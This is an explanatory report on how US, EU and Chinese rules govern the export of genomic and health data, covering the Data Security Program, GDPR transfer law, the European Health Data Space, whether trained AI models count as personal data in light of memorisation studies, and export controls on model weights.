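Research that the US government pays for is exempt. A hospital with a federal grant for genomic research could hire a Chinese laboratory to study thousands of Americans' genomes, a contract that would be illegal with private money. The exemption lets the agencies that award grants set their own conditions, so that researchers don't face two sets of rules. The National Institutes of Health has since closed its controlled-access databases to the six countries. Private donors may pay part of the cost, but the grant has to cover the transfer itself, so a grant that only pays for a sequencing machine doesn't exempt what the hospital later does with the data.

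The Data Security Program (DSP) has no general exemption for privately funded research, but it covers only commercial deals. An American scientist may therefore send bulk genomic data to a colleague in China for a joint paper if neither side pays the other. If the Chinese university gives the American a research grant and expects the data in return, the exchange is illegal data brokerage.

The department chose not to control unpaid scientific exchange, which leaves a serious gap in a rule meant to keep genetic data from foreign governments. A Chinese university that receives genomes as a gift is probably no better able to refuse its government's demands than a company that bought them.

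The DSP also does not cover data already lawfully available in open repositories. A laboratory that posts 600 Americans' genomes online for anyone to download for free therefore appears not to violate the rule, although privacy law or the patients' consent forms might forbid it. China requires its researchers to provide a report and a backup before they post such data.

Drug approvals have a separate exemption. A company that wants to sell a medicine in China may give the Chinese regulator the patient data it requires, as long as the company has removed patients' names or replaced them with codes and keeps records of the transfer. It may use a local agent to submit the application if Chinese law requires one, but it may not hire a Chinese firm to store and organise the data merely for convenience.

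A broader exemption covers clinical trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates or that support an application to it. A hospital in Shanghai can take part in such a trial and handle Americans' genetic data if that is a normal part of the work. Safety monitoring after approval is also exempt if the data includes no names and the monitoring is necessary for FDA authorisation.

This exemption does not cover a search for new drug targets that supports no FDA application. China similarly distinguishes approval trials from exploratory research. An American drug company also cannot avoid the restriction by using its own subsidiary in China, because the DSP lets corporate groups share data for payroll and other administration, but not for research and development.

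### Information that the president can't control

IEEPA gives the president no power to restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this limit in 1988 to stop sanctions from blocking the exchange of books, films and similar works with hostile countries. In 1994 it extended the protection to every format and means of transmission. The department was using the president's powers under IEEPA, so it had to exempt the same material from the DSP.

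Read literally, the exemption could nullify the rule, because a file of genomes is information. The department prevents this by limiting the exemption to "expressive material" and excluding data that is technical, functional or otherwise non-expressive. On this reading, an American may sell a Chinese reader a journal article about a gene but not the 150 genomes it is based on. The department also excludes anything that doesn't fully exist when the parties make their deal, such as datasets made to order.

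The law protects "any information" and doesn't use the word "expressive". Its list of examples is expressly incomplete and includes news wire feeds, which consist largely of plain facts. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this protection to block restrictions on TikTok.

The department's reading still seems more sensible. Most of the examples in the law are ways of publishing ideas or art, and Congress was worried about censorship. If every digital file were protected, a president could use IEEPA to stop a shipment of machine parts but not the sale of the designs for them. The TikTok cases concerned a video-sharing app, so they don't settle how a court would treat a database of DNA sequences. But the department's position depends on how it interprets a few words, and a court could disagree.

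### Selling to everyone else

An American company may sell bulk genomes to a buyer in France or Japan, but the contract must bar the buyer from selling or licensing them to a country of concern or a covered person. If the American company learns of or suspects a breach, it must report it to the department within 14 days. It needs no such clause when it buys genomes from a European company, because no foreigner gains access to American data.

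The clause has to cover only resale and licensing, so it needn't stop the buyer from hiring people in China. The supply contracts that American companies sign with other foreigners don't need the clause. In another of the rule's examples, a US company that sells DNA testing kits stores its customers' genomes with a foreign cloud company. The cloud company isn't a covered person, but it hires staff who live in a country of concern to manage the database. This arrangement doesn't break the rule unless someone set it up to evade the rule.

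A US cloud company that did the same would be breaking the law, as the genomics clinic example showed. The rule doesn't cover the foreign company's employment contracts because they are between foreigners. The genomes are equally exposed in both cases, though this may be a sensible limit on American jurisdiction. The department doesn't generally expect American companies to investigate whom their foreign suppliers employ.

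### Records, audits and penalties

Companies with restricted deals have the heaviest duties. They need a written compliance programme that tracks what data is involved, who receives it, how it is sent and what the recipient does with it. An independent auditor, who can be an employee but not a covered person, must check the arrangements every year. The company keeps the audit report for ten years and hands it over only if the department asks.

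Anyone who rejects an offer of illegal data brokerage must report it within 14 days. A company with a restricted cloud computing deal must file a yearly report if covered persons own at least a quarter of the company. These reports describe the deals but don't include the data, whereas the reports China requires in advance come with a backup copy of the data for the state.

Licences play a much smaller part than in China. The department can license a deal that the DSP would otherwise ban, but it will normally refuse unless the applicant shows a compelling reason, such as an emergency or an imminent threat to public safety. When it wrote the rule, the department expected only 15 to 25 companies or individuals to apply each year. A company that is unsure about a planned deal can instead ask for an advisory opinion, which the department aims to give within 30 days of receiving all the information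 it needs.

The 2025 rule set the maximum civil penalty at $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. The fixed sum rises each year with inflation. An illegal $5 million sale of genomes could therefore cost the seller $10 million. Deliberate violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

The DSP's main bans apply only to people who knew what they were doing or reasonably should have known, whereas other programmes under IEEPA can punish people who had no idea that they were breaking the law. When judging what a company should have known, the department considers how sophisticated the company is and how sensitive its data are, so a large genetics company would find it hard to claim that it didn't know who its contractors were.

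## How does the European Union control health and genetic data that leave it?

EU law treats the protection of personal data as an individual right, and its rules on sending data abroad are meant to preserve that protection after the data leaves. The Austrian privacy group noyb says in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the EU has generally prohibited exports of personal data since 1995, so that nobody can get around its privacy rules by moving the data elsewhere. The prohibition covers every destination outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), so a hospital in Milan needs a legal ground to send a patient's genome abroad, whether to Boston or Beijing. It applies even to a single genome, while the American rule starts above 100 people and China's automatic security review above 500.

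### Genetic data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in use since 2018, puts genetic data in a special category with health records, religious beliefs and a few other kinds of sensitive data. It prohibits the use of such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or scientific research under legal safeguards. Sending the data outside the European Economic Area needs a separate justification.

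The simplest legal route for sending personal data out of the EU is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that another country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Data can then go there without further formalities. The Commission has made such a decision for Switzerland but not for China.

If the European Commission has not decided that the recipient's country protects data adequately, the sender usually signs standard contractual clauses. The Commission wrote these clauses, which commit the recipient to protecting the data to European standards. Corporate groups can adopt binding internal rules instead, and the GDPR also allows approved codes of conduct and certificates.

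When no other legal route is available, a transfer can still rely on one of a short list of exceptions. For example, a person can explicitly consent to a transfer after hearing about the risks, and a travel agent can send a customer's name to a foreign hotel because the booking requires it. Regulators interpret these exceptions narrowly, which makes them a poor basis for a research programme that sends genomes abroad every month.

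### What Schrems II added

A contract binds the recipient but not the recipient's government. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems built two court cases on that weakness. In 2015 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down the first EU-US adequacy decision, called Safe Harbour. It struck down the successor, Privacy Shield, on 16 July 2020 in the judgment known as Schrems II (Wery, 2020, *Le privacy shield est annulé par la Cour de justice !*). The court objected to American surveillance practices and to Europeans' lack of proper redress, according to a note by the US law firm WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

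Schrems II left standard contracts valid but required the sender to check whether the law of the recipient's country would let the recipient comply with the contract. If it wouldn't, the sender must add effective protection, such as encryption, or not send the data.

A hospital that wants to share genomes with a laboratory in Shanghai must therefore consider what Chinese authorities could demand from that laboratory. The privacy law names no rival states, but it leaves hospital lawyers to assess foreign intelligence services, which they know little about. As under the American rule, encryption rarely helps if the laboratory has to analyse the genomes.

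### The EU-US arrangement in late 2026

The third EU-US adequacy decision, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023 and is still in force. It covers only American organisations that sign up to its principles. More than 3,700 have done so, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Members must be under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Department of Transportation. This excludes most non-profit hospitals and universities, so much of American medical research gets no direct benefit from the framework.

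Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. The court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025, and Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October. He argues that the American body that hears complaints about surveillance isn't independent and that US intelligence agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, points out that Latombe also had to show that the framework affected him directly. The appeal could fail on that point without settling whether the framework is sound.

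The framework faced a second threat on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the FTC without cause. EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection, and the European Commission's decision refers to the FTC 259 times by noyb's count. In July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, asked the Commission to review the framework. At a conference in November, EU and US officials said it still worked. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework and not government access to data.

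noyb has an answer to that. The complaints body sits inside the US Justice Department, and its independence rests on an executive order that the president can change. That seems the more serious weakness, because surveillance brought down both earlier agreements. It also matters to hospitals outside the framework. A judgment about the FTC alone would leave standard contracts usable, whereas one about surveillance would cast doubt on contracts with American recipients too.

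### Is coded data still personal?

The GDPR's term for replacing patients' names with codes is pseudonymisation. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data isn't automatically personal for everyone who holds it. It may be personal for the hospital with the key but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way of identifying the patients.

This could free much coded health data from the transfer rules, but genomes are the least likely to qualify, because relatives' DNA can identify a patient. The case was also about what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data, so it didn't settle whether a hospital that keeps the key exports personal data when it sends the coded file abroad.

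In November 2025 the Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member governments disagreed. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that their position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the law hasn't changed. If the Council's version prevails, hospitals will get clearer instructions on coding data, but the basic question of who can identify the patient will remain.

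### How the European Health Data Space works

The GDPR sets the conditions under which a hospital may share data without requiring it to, whereas the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) makes sharing an obligation. The regulation sets up the European Health Data Space (EHDS), a system for using health records across the EU. One part covers treatment, and the other covers secondary use, which means research, policymaking, AI training and other purposes beyond the patient's own care.

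For secondary use, data holders such as hospitals, disease registries and biobanks must describe their datasets in a public catalogue and supply them when an official body asks. These duties cover human genetic data, other molecular data and clinical trial data. Individual researchers and very small firms are exempt unless national law includes them.

Researchers apply for data to a health data access body, and each country must have at least one. The application must list the people who would see the data and state the purpose, the expected benefit and the planned safeguards. The Regulation permits research to improve care, which expressly includes training and testing AI systems. It prohibits using the data for advertising, insurance pricing or weapons development. The body must publish each application soon after receiving it, which neither China nor the United States requires.

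The access body then decides whether to issue a permit. It checks that the applicant is qualified and needs the data requested. It must supply anonymous data unless the applicant shows that this wouldn't be enough. In that case it supplies coded data, and either the body or a trusted third party keeps the key. It must also consider risks to national defence and public security, which officials assess case by case, without a list of hostile countries. Someone who needs only statistics can make a simpler request, which gives no access to individual records.

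The body has three months to decide on an application, the holder has three months to deliver the data, and the body normally has two more to prepare it. A straightforward application would take about eight months even if everyone met the deadlines, and up to 14 if both the body and the holder used their extensions. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended for ten more.

Researchers work on the records in a secure processing environment, a controlled system like UK Biobank's platform. Only the people named in the permit may enter, and the operator records what they do there. The access body must review anything they want to take out and may release only non-personal data. UK Biobank had no such check before the 2026 leak. How well the check works will depend on the staff, who must recognise when a harmless-looking table could identify a patient with an unusual diagnosis. Anyone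 who extracts personal data faces a large fine.

None of this requires patients' consent. Patients can opt out without giving a reason and reverse that decision later, but opting out doesn't affect permits already issued. Countries may also let public authorities use the data of people who have opted out, for important purposes and under certain conditions. This is a considerable compromise for a system that starts from the individual's rights, but a consent requirement would probably have left researchers with incomplete and unrepresentative data.

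### Storage, foreign orders and foreign applicants

Five articles of the Regulation deal with the world outside the EU. Article 87 requires access bodies and their contractors to store and process personal health data in the EU or in a place with an adequacy decision. This is stricter than the GDPR because a standard contract isn't enough. *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on international and third country access* (Cascini, Valenzano and colleagues, 2026), a draft by experts from several national health authorities and research bodies, says that an American company may still run the system from a data centre in Frankfurt unless national law forbids it. US courts can order American cloud companies to hand over data they hold abroad, so keeping the data in Europe only partly protects it.

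Article 88 covers data that counts as anonymous. A table about nine people with a rare disease might count as anonymous today and still let someone identify them with better tools in a few years. If sending such data abroad carries a risk of re-identification, the Regulation classes it as highly sensitive, and the Commission can attach conditions to the transfer. In April 2026, Cascini and colleagues described those conditions as still to come. Article 88 applies only to data released through an access body, so it doesn't cover anonymous data that holders publish in open databases.

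Foreign governments may also ask for non-personal data directly. Under Article 89, a foreign court order has force only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. Without an agreement, if complying might breach European law, an access body or researcher may hand over data only if the foreign legal system requires reasons for the order, lets the recipient object before a court, and allows that court to take European legal interests into account. The GDPR has its own rule on foreign orders for personal data.

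Under Article 90, the GDPR governs transfers of personal health data, and countries may add conditions. These rules may apply even when the records stay in the secure environment. Cascini and colleagues warn that a researcher in Boston who reads coded records on a European server may be receiving a transfer, depending on how the system works and what appears on the screen. The Chinese draft rules of May 2026 leave a similar question open.

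Under Article 91, an applicant from outside the area is eligible only if the Commission has formally recognised their country. A country can qualify in two ways. It can connect its own access system to HealthData@EU, the network that will link the national bodies, which means following essentially all the EU's rules on secondary use. Or it can show that it gives European researchers access to its health data on terms no more restrictive than the EU's. The Commission can withdraw recognition if the terms get worse.

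China would probably fail the second test, since foreigners there need a Chinese partner and, for most research, a licence. Many friendly countries might also fail because they have no comparable system for sharing health records. The American rule targets six countries, but the EHDS will at first exclude applicants from every country outside the area, until the Commission recognises some. A hospital can still share data voluntarily under the GDPR, which makes the exclusion less drastic. Eligibility also depends on where the applicant is established, not who owns it, so a Danish subsidiary of an American or Chinese company appears to be eligible. China's own rules, by contrast, would treat a foreign-owned subsidiary as foreign.

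### A ten-year timetable

The EHDS Regulation entered into force in March 2025, but researchers can't use it yet.

| From 26 March | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Articles 87 to 91 apply; countries must have named their access bodies, and the Commission must have set the technical rules for secure environments |
| 2029 | Researchers can apply for most kinds of health data |
| 2031 | Genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials and research cohorts are added |
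| 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join HealthData@EU |

The articles on foreign access will have little effect before 2029, when access bodies start to issue permits. Until 2035, foreign applicants can qualify only through reciprocal access, and Cascini and colleagues found no precise timeline for the Commission's decisions on reciprocity. The rules will cover biobank data from 2029 and genetic data from 2031, but they don't specify which date applies to genomes held in biobanks.

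### Why genetic data may get 27 sets of rules

Article 51(4) of the new Regulation allows each member state to set stricter rules for genetic data, other molecular data, biobanks and wellness apps. This preserves the freedom countries already had under the GDPR to add their own conditions for genetic data. The stated aim is to safeguard the "sensitivity and value" of the data, and the word "value" suggests that governments were thinking of more than privacy.

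A country might require consent or extra ethical approval, or limit access from abroad. The Regulation does not specify how strict these measures may be, so it is unclear whether a government could keep its citizens' genomes out of the system almost entirely.

National practice on access from outside the EU already varies. In a survey of authorities by Cascini and colleagues, Portugal, France and Norway reported legislation of their own, while 14 countries, including Italy, Finland and Spain, said they had no specific law beyond the GDPR. Some of those 14 are still strict in practice. Lithuania and the Czech Republic use restrictions such as releasing only aggregate statistics or limiting access to users inside the area, and Hungary reviews sensitive transfers on constitutional or security grounds. Respondents from Portugal, Croatia and the Czech Republic complained about the lack of common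 procedures.

The draft guideline expects the EHDS to reduce this fragmentation. That seems likely for ordinary health records, since every country will use the same application form and criteria. It seems optimistic for genomes, because the Regulation lets governments keep their differing rules or add new ones. The Commission has until March 2033, only two years after genetic data enters the system, to examine how countries have used this exception.

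The guideline is not binding and doesn't represent the Commission's position. According to the guideline, the Commission can recognise a country but not a single institution, so a foreign university can't qualify on its own, however strong its reputation. The guideline also suggests that the Commission could recognise a country for only some kinds of data.

### A Boston laboratory asks for Danish and Italian records

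Suppose a laboratory at a non-profit hospital in Boston wants to train a model to diagnose inherited heart disease, using the records and genomes of 20,000 patients in Denmark and 30,000 in Italy.

In December 2026, an American non-profit hospital that wants Danish and Italian health records to train a model has no access body to apply to under the European Health Data Space (EHDS). It has to find Danish and Italian hospitals that are willing to share, and they need a lawful basis for using the data in research as well as one for sending it. The Data Privacy Framework probably doesn't cover a non-profit hospital, so the partners would sign standard contracts and assess American surveillance law. The European hospitals could avoid exporting the records by running the training software on their own computers.

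From 2029 the laboratory could apply for the medical records, but only if the Commission had recognised the United States. Full recognition seems unlikely, because no American authority can require hospitals across the country to open their records to European researchers. Recognition limited to genomic data is more plausible, because the United States could point to the National Institutes of Health's controlled-access databases, which it has not closed to EU countries. But it wouldn't let the laboratory apply for the medical records, which it needs to know who fell ill.

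The Boston researchers' realistic option is to work with a European partner, such as a university in Copenhagen, which could apply for the permit and do the training itself. The permit would have to name the Boston researchers before they could look at the records, and even then their access from Massachusetts might count as a transfer and require the standard contract.

If the United States gained full recognition, the laboratory could send one application to the Danish body, which would pass it to Italy. Each country would decide about its own data, so Italy could refuse even if Denmark agreed. The laboratory would have to explain why anonymous data wouldn't be enough, which is fairly easy for a model that has to link each patient's genes to their medical history. It would also pay fees, which might be higher than a European university's because countries may offer discounts to certain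 users inside the EU.

The genomes would become available from 2031, subject to any stricter rules in either country. Italy reported in the survey that it had no special law on foreign access, but it could adopt one before then. The Danish and Italian data might also be held in two separate environments. The Commission can provide a shared one if both countries ask. Otherwise the laboratory would have to train the model on one country's data, then get permission to move the partly trained model to the other environment.

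The same check applies when the work is finished. The laboratory can take away its accuracy figures if they reveal nothing about individual patients, but the model only if the access bodies accept that its weights contain no personal data.

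## Do these rules already cover AI models trained on the data?

The American rule and European privacy law can both apply to a trained model if someone could recover the training data from it. They differ on how much of the data must be recoverable, and neither controls a model based on what it can do. It appears to be unsettled whether China's rules cover trained models.

### The chatbot in the American rule

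The Justice Department wrote an AI example into the Data Security Program (DSP). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025) describes a US subsidiary of a company headquartered in a country of concern. The subsidiary trains a chatbot on bulk health data about Americans and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. The chatbot can reproduce health records in answer to some prompts, though that isn't its main commercial use. Selling the parent a subscription is illegal, but the training itself appears to be lawful because the subsidiary is a US person.

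The DSP applies only to deals that give a country of concern or a covered person access to the data, and the Department of Justice concedes that a licence to use a chatbot doesn't necessarily do that. The first step of the argument is that this licence does, because the chatbot can disclose the records. The department's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025), the notice that explains the rule, defines access to include the ability to obtain or read data, so the parent needn't have extracted any records.

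The subsidiary must also have known, or reasonably should have known, that customers could extract the records. It can't defend itself by pointing out that the licence doesn't mention the records. What a developer "should have known" is less clear if it never tested its model. The department says it generally wouldn't hold a seller liable if the seller took reasonable precautions but a buyer deceived it. By analogy, a developer that tested carefully and found nothing should be at less risk of liability than one that didn't test.

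Finally, the licence has to count as data brokerage, and it does because the records would pass from the subsidiary to customers who didn't collect them from the patients. It makes no difference that the subsidiary sells a chatbot.

A model that can't reproduce its training data seems to fall outside the ban, since its users get no access to the data. The ban is harder to apply to a model that can reproduce a little of its data. The example assumes that the chatbot can disclose bulk data, which for health records means data on more than 10,000 people. If a model trained on 50,000 patients' records could reproduce only 30 of them, a literal reading would allow the sale. For genomes the limit is 100 people, so a model could exceed it by disclosing far fewer people's data.

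Free release is a bigger gap. The DSP covers only commercial deals, so a developer that published its model's weights for anyone to download would appear to escape the ban, even if the model could reproduce thousands of genomes. A Chinese company could then download the model for free, even though the DSP would stop the company from paying to query it.

The example is also narrower than the danger the department describes. The department argues that a hostile state could learn about the health of a large population from a fairly small sample. It compares this to Meta's advertising tools, which can find a million similar people from a list of 1,000 customers, with as few as 100 of them in a given country. *Justice Department Issues Final Rule* adds that countries of concern increasingly use bulk data to develop AI. A model that had learned the patterns in Americans' health records without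 retaining any of the records would give a buyer much of the benefit of having them, and nothing in the chatbot example would prevent its sale.

### When does a model count as personal data in Europe?

Under European law, the question is whether the weights are themselves personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* at the request of the Irish privacy regulator. The Board said that personal information may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the model wasn't designed to give it out, so a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

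Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or that a user could obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. Both likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data. Regulators must consider any method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given its cost, the time it takes and the technology available.

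Whether the rules cover a model can therefore depend on who has access to it, even if the model doesn't change. The Board expects a model that only a hospital's employees can use to face less testing than one open to an unknown number of people using unknown methods. A hospital might treat its model as anonymous while only employees can use it, but no longer be able to once it publishes the weights. Filters that block revealing answers help when people can only query the model, but they may do nothing to stop someone who has the weights.

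The developer has to supply evidence that the model is anonymous. The Board suggests tests against several known attacks, including attempts to make the model repeat its training data and to find out whether a particular person was in that data. It also warns that passing a test proves resistance only to that kind of attack. If the documents don't let a regulator confirm that the model is anonymous, the regulator may conclude that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

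If a model is anonymous and using it involves no personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to its use, even if the developer broke the law in training it. If the model isn't anonymous, sending the weights to Boston should need the same kind of legal ground as sending the patients' records. An organisation that takes over such a model must also make an appropriate check that the developer obtained the data lawfully. The Board's analysis didn't cover the special rules for genetic and other sensitive data, so a model trained on genomes may face further obstacles.

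Two later developments could affect this test, though neither was mainly about AI models. If the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*, the 2025 judgment on coded data, extends to models, a hospital that recognises its own patients in a model's output might hold personal data, while a foreign company with the same weights might not. That would be hard to reconcile with the Board's opinion, which takes account of anyone who could reasonably get hold of the model. The Digital Omnibus could also take more models outside the GDPR, but only if the Commission's narrower definition of personal data survives the negotiations.

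### Can a model leave a European secure environment?

Researchers who train AI in a secure environment under the European Health Data Space (EHDS) may take out only non-personal data. There is no obvious reason to treat model weights differently from other outputs, so the Board's test would presumably determine whether they can leave. A model that fails the test would have to stay in the environment, though approved users could perhaps still run it there.

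The access bodies will find this hard to apply, because nobody can look through seven billion weights the way an official looks through a table. National authorities already struggle with simpler material, and several told Cascini and colleagues that they have difficulty telling anonymised data from personal data in practice. Even weights that pass might face extra conditions on transfer to the United States if the Commission applied its planned rules on re-identifiable anonymous data to model weights.

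The American rule applies earlier, when someone gets access to the data. One commenter asked the Justice Department to distinguish between analysing data in a secure environment and exporting it. The department refused, and it treats both as export when a covered person gets the access. A Chinese company therefore couldn't buy the right to train a model on 150 Americans' genomes in a secure environment, whatever it planned to take away.

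### Would China treat the weights as genetic information?

No provision in the Chinese rules described earlier clearly settles whether they cover AI models trained on the data. Human genetic resources include information derived from samples, which arguably covers weights trained on patients' genomes. But weights arguably describe statistical patterns and contain no one's genome. The 2023 Rules leave the question open even for ordinary group results, which are a much more familiar case than models.

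Whether model weights count as genetic information would matter little between the partners in the 600-patient cancer study, because both may already use the genomes, but it would matter if the Shanghai hospital wanted to publish a model trained on them. If the weights count, the hospital would have to take the same steps as for publishing the genomes, and the backup for the state would presumably be a copy of the model. Otherwise, none of these steps would apply. China's privacy law raises a separate question, much like the European one, about whether the model could still reveal an identifiable patient. A cautious hospital would ask the health commission before publishing.

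### What researchers have got out of trained models

These legal tests depend on whether a model has memorised its training data, meaning that it retains the data in a form someone can extract. Until recently, most of the evidence for memorisation came from models trained on ordinary text. Experiments now show that DNA and medical models memorise data too, although the amount found depends heavily on the model and the method of attack.

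Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, planted 100 random DNA sequences, each 64 letters long, among 1,000 background sequences. Some planted sequences appeared once and others up to 20 times. The researchers trained four models on the mixture, then gave each model the start of a planted sequence and checked whether it could complete the rest. Evo, the largest model, with seven billion weights, recovered every planted sequence in the three tests that used real genomes as the background, including those that appeared only once. When the background was random DNA, it recovered 63 to 69 percent.

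A small model built for the study recovered about a tenth of the planted sequences that appeared once in its training data and at least 88 percent of those that appeared 20 times. DNABERT-2, a widely used model, recovered only 12 to 15 percent, however often they appeared. But it predicted the planted sequences much better than unfamiliar DNA, so it had retained information about them that a developer running only the recovery test would have missed.

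The researchers made the datasets small because this makes memorisation more likely. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of attacking a model as its developers had released it. They used a seven-billion-weight version of Evo 2, Evo's successor, which was trained on a public collection of more than 8.8 trillion DNA letters. They prompted it with short stretches of DNA from plasmids (small loops of DNA, found mostly in bacteria) and from viruses that infect bacteria. For each prompt, they requested up to 30 continuations of 5,000 letters. When at least eight of these were nearly identical, they took this as a sign that the model might be reciting its training data.

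About 91,000 prompts produced 888 such groups. In 85 of them, at least one continuation matched 500 or more letters of training data almost exactly, and the longest match covered the full 5,000 letters. But related organisms share a lot of DNA, so a match can occur without memorisation. After the researchers kept only matches to a single record and removed repetitive DNA, 22 groups were left. Eleven remained after they also excluded DNA with a near-identical relative in the collection that supplied the prompts, and only four remained after a stricter version of that check. The attack works, but it recovered very little training data for the effort.

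Neither study recovered an identifiable person's genome. Human DNA would also need a different measure of success, because people's genomes are almost identical and most long stretches reveal little about whose they are. The identifying information is in the variants, and Nemecek and colleagues note that a few hundred are enough to identify most people. A model could therefore reveal someone's identity without reproducing any long passage.

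It can be hard to tell whether a model has memorised a patient's medical record or is just good at predicting what it contains. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model that continues a patient's hospital record. They removed entries directly related to a sensitive diagnosis and counted how often the model supplied the diagnosis anyway. Given only basic details such as age and sex, the model supplied it in at most 30 percent of attempts for each patient. Given the first 50 entries, it did so in more than 30 percent of attempts for 202 patients in the mental health test, and the diagnosis was correct for 72 percent of them.

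Some of these predictions are sound medical inference. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, as a doctor might. The researchers were more suspicious when it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little beyond a history of falls, but that could also be inference, since doctors associate falls with drinking. A regulator checking whether a model has leaked personal data will have to judge many cases like these.

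The most troubling results concern a more modest attack, which reveals only whether a patient's data was in the training set. Even that can be sensitive if, say, everyone in the set had cancer. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, ran this attack on seven sets of medical images, heart traces and health records. For each set, they trained 200 models on different random selections of patients, then compared the models trained on a given patient's data with those that weren't. On average, the attack did little better than guessing, but it was almost perfect for a few patients.

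Larger models increased the risk to patients. In a collection of skin images, the share of patients for whom the attack almost always worked rose from none with a small model to one in ten with a much larger and more accurate one. In a set of emergency department records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were also more than twice as common among the most exposed records as in the whole set. But the attacker must already have at least part of the patient's record, so the attack is more useful to an insurer or an intelligence service than to a stranger.

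### How the legal tests would apply

The same model could be lawful to sell under the American rule and still count as personal data in Europe. The table assumes that the developer sells access to a covered person and that the attack is realistic.

| What a user can get from the model | American chatbot example | European Data Protection Board's test |
|---|---|---|
| The genomes of 150 people in the training data | Illegal | Personal data |
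| One person's genome | Probably lawful | Personal data |
| Only whether a given person was in the training data | Probably lawful | Probably personal data |
| Only patterns across a population | Apparently lawful | Anonymous |

The results of Knolle and colleagues are a particular problem for the European test because it protects each person, while developers usually report an average. Checking every patient as Knolle and colleagues did would require training 200 extra models, which is feasible for a small diagnostic model but not for a very large one. They also point out that training a model at each hospital, so that the records never move, gives no protection against attacks on the finished model. If the Boston laboratory got its heart disease model back from Danish and Italian hospitals in this way, it might still be importing personal data.

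A model that passes today's tests may also fail when someone invents a better attack. An access body can't recall weights once they have left, so it has to guess at future attacks as well as test current ones. This is a reason to limit memorisation during training. Differential privacy, a technique that mathematically limits how much any one record can affect a model, reduced the risk to individual patients in experiments by Knolle and colleagues, but it can also make a model less accurate.

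A developer that managed to remove every recoverable record from its model could export it freely from Europe and, going by the chatbot example, sell it to a Chinese company. That is the right result for a privacy law, because the patients are safe. It works less well for a rule meant to stop a rival state from benefiting from Americans' data, because the buyer still gets everything useful that the model learned.

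### A dangerous model trained on harmless data

All of these rules apply to a model only if it contains personal or genetic data. The DNA that Mao and colleagues recovered from Evo 2 came from public records of viruses and plasmids, so even if the model could reproduce all of it, nobody would have broken a rule on human genetic data. But Mao and colleagues also cite research into ways of getting DNA models to produce sequences related to dangerous pathogens. That risk comes from a model's capabilities and would be just as great if the model had memorised nothing.

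A general language model trained on public chemistry and biology papers could pose a similar risk. Removing personal data from its training set would satisfy a privacy regulator but wouldn't make the model safer. Controlling it would take a rule aimed at its abilities or its weights, such as an export control. Under data law alone, the Boston laboratory's heart disease model might have to stay on a server in Copenhagen, while anyone could download a model that could help design a pathogen.

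## What controls on AI weights and training data have governments tried?

Governments have mostly used export control law, which can cover a model because of what it helps people do, regardless of its training data. The United States wrote a rule on model weights that it never enforced. In June 2026 it ordered one company to cut off foreign users of two models, then withdrew the order 18 days later. China requires a licence to export certain AI techniques. Restricting training data because it is hazardous is still mainly a proposal.

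### What ordinary export law covers

Governments keep lists of controlled items, such as missile parts and certain machine tools, and most entries also cover related software and "technology". Many countries base their lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states agree on what to control. It defines technology as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. SIPRI says this definition could conceivably include algorithms, training data and trained models, but only if they pass a further test.

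The information must be "required" for the item to reach the performance that makes it controlled. If a company trains a model to guide a controlled missile, the learning algorithm would probably not count as required, because many harmless products use the same one. The training data is less clear, because raw aerial photographs have many uses but become more specific to the missile as engineers select and label them for guidance. The finished weights are the most likely to qualify, either as required technology or as software "specially designed" for the missile. A general chatbot that can explain some rocketry is much harder to classify.

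Basic scientific research and information in the public domain are generally exempt, which helps developers who publish their weights. "Catch-all" rules cover unlisted software and technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. These rules work only if someone knows where a file is going. Electronic transfers are hard to detect, and SIPRI adds that some researchers may not realise they are exporters.

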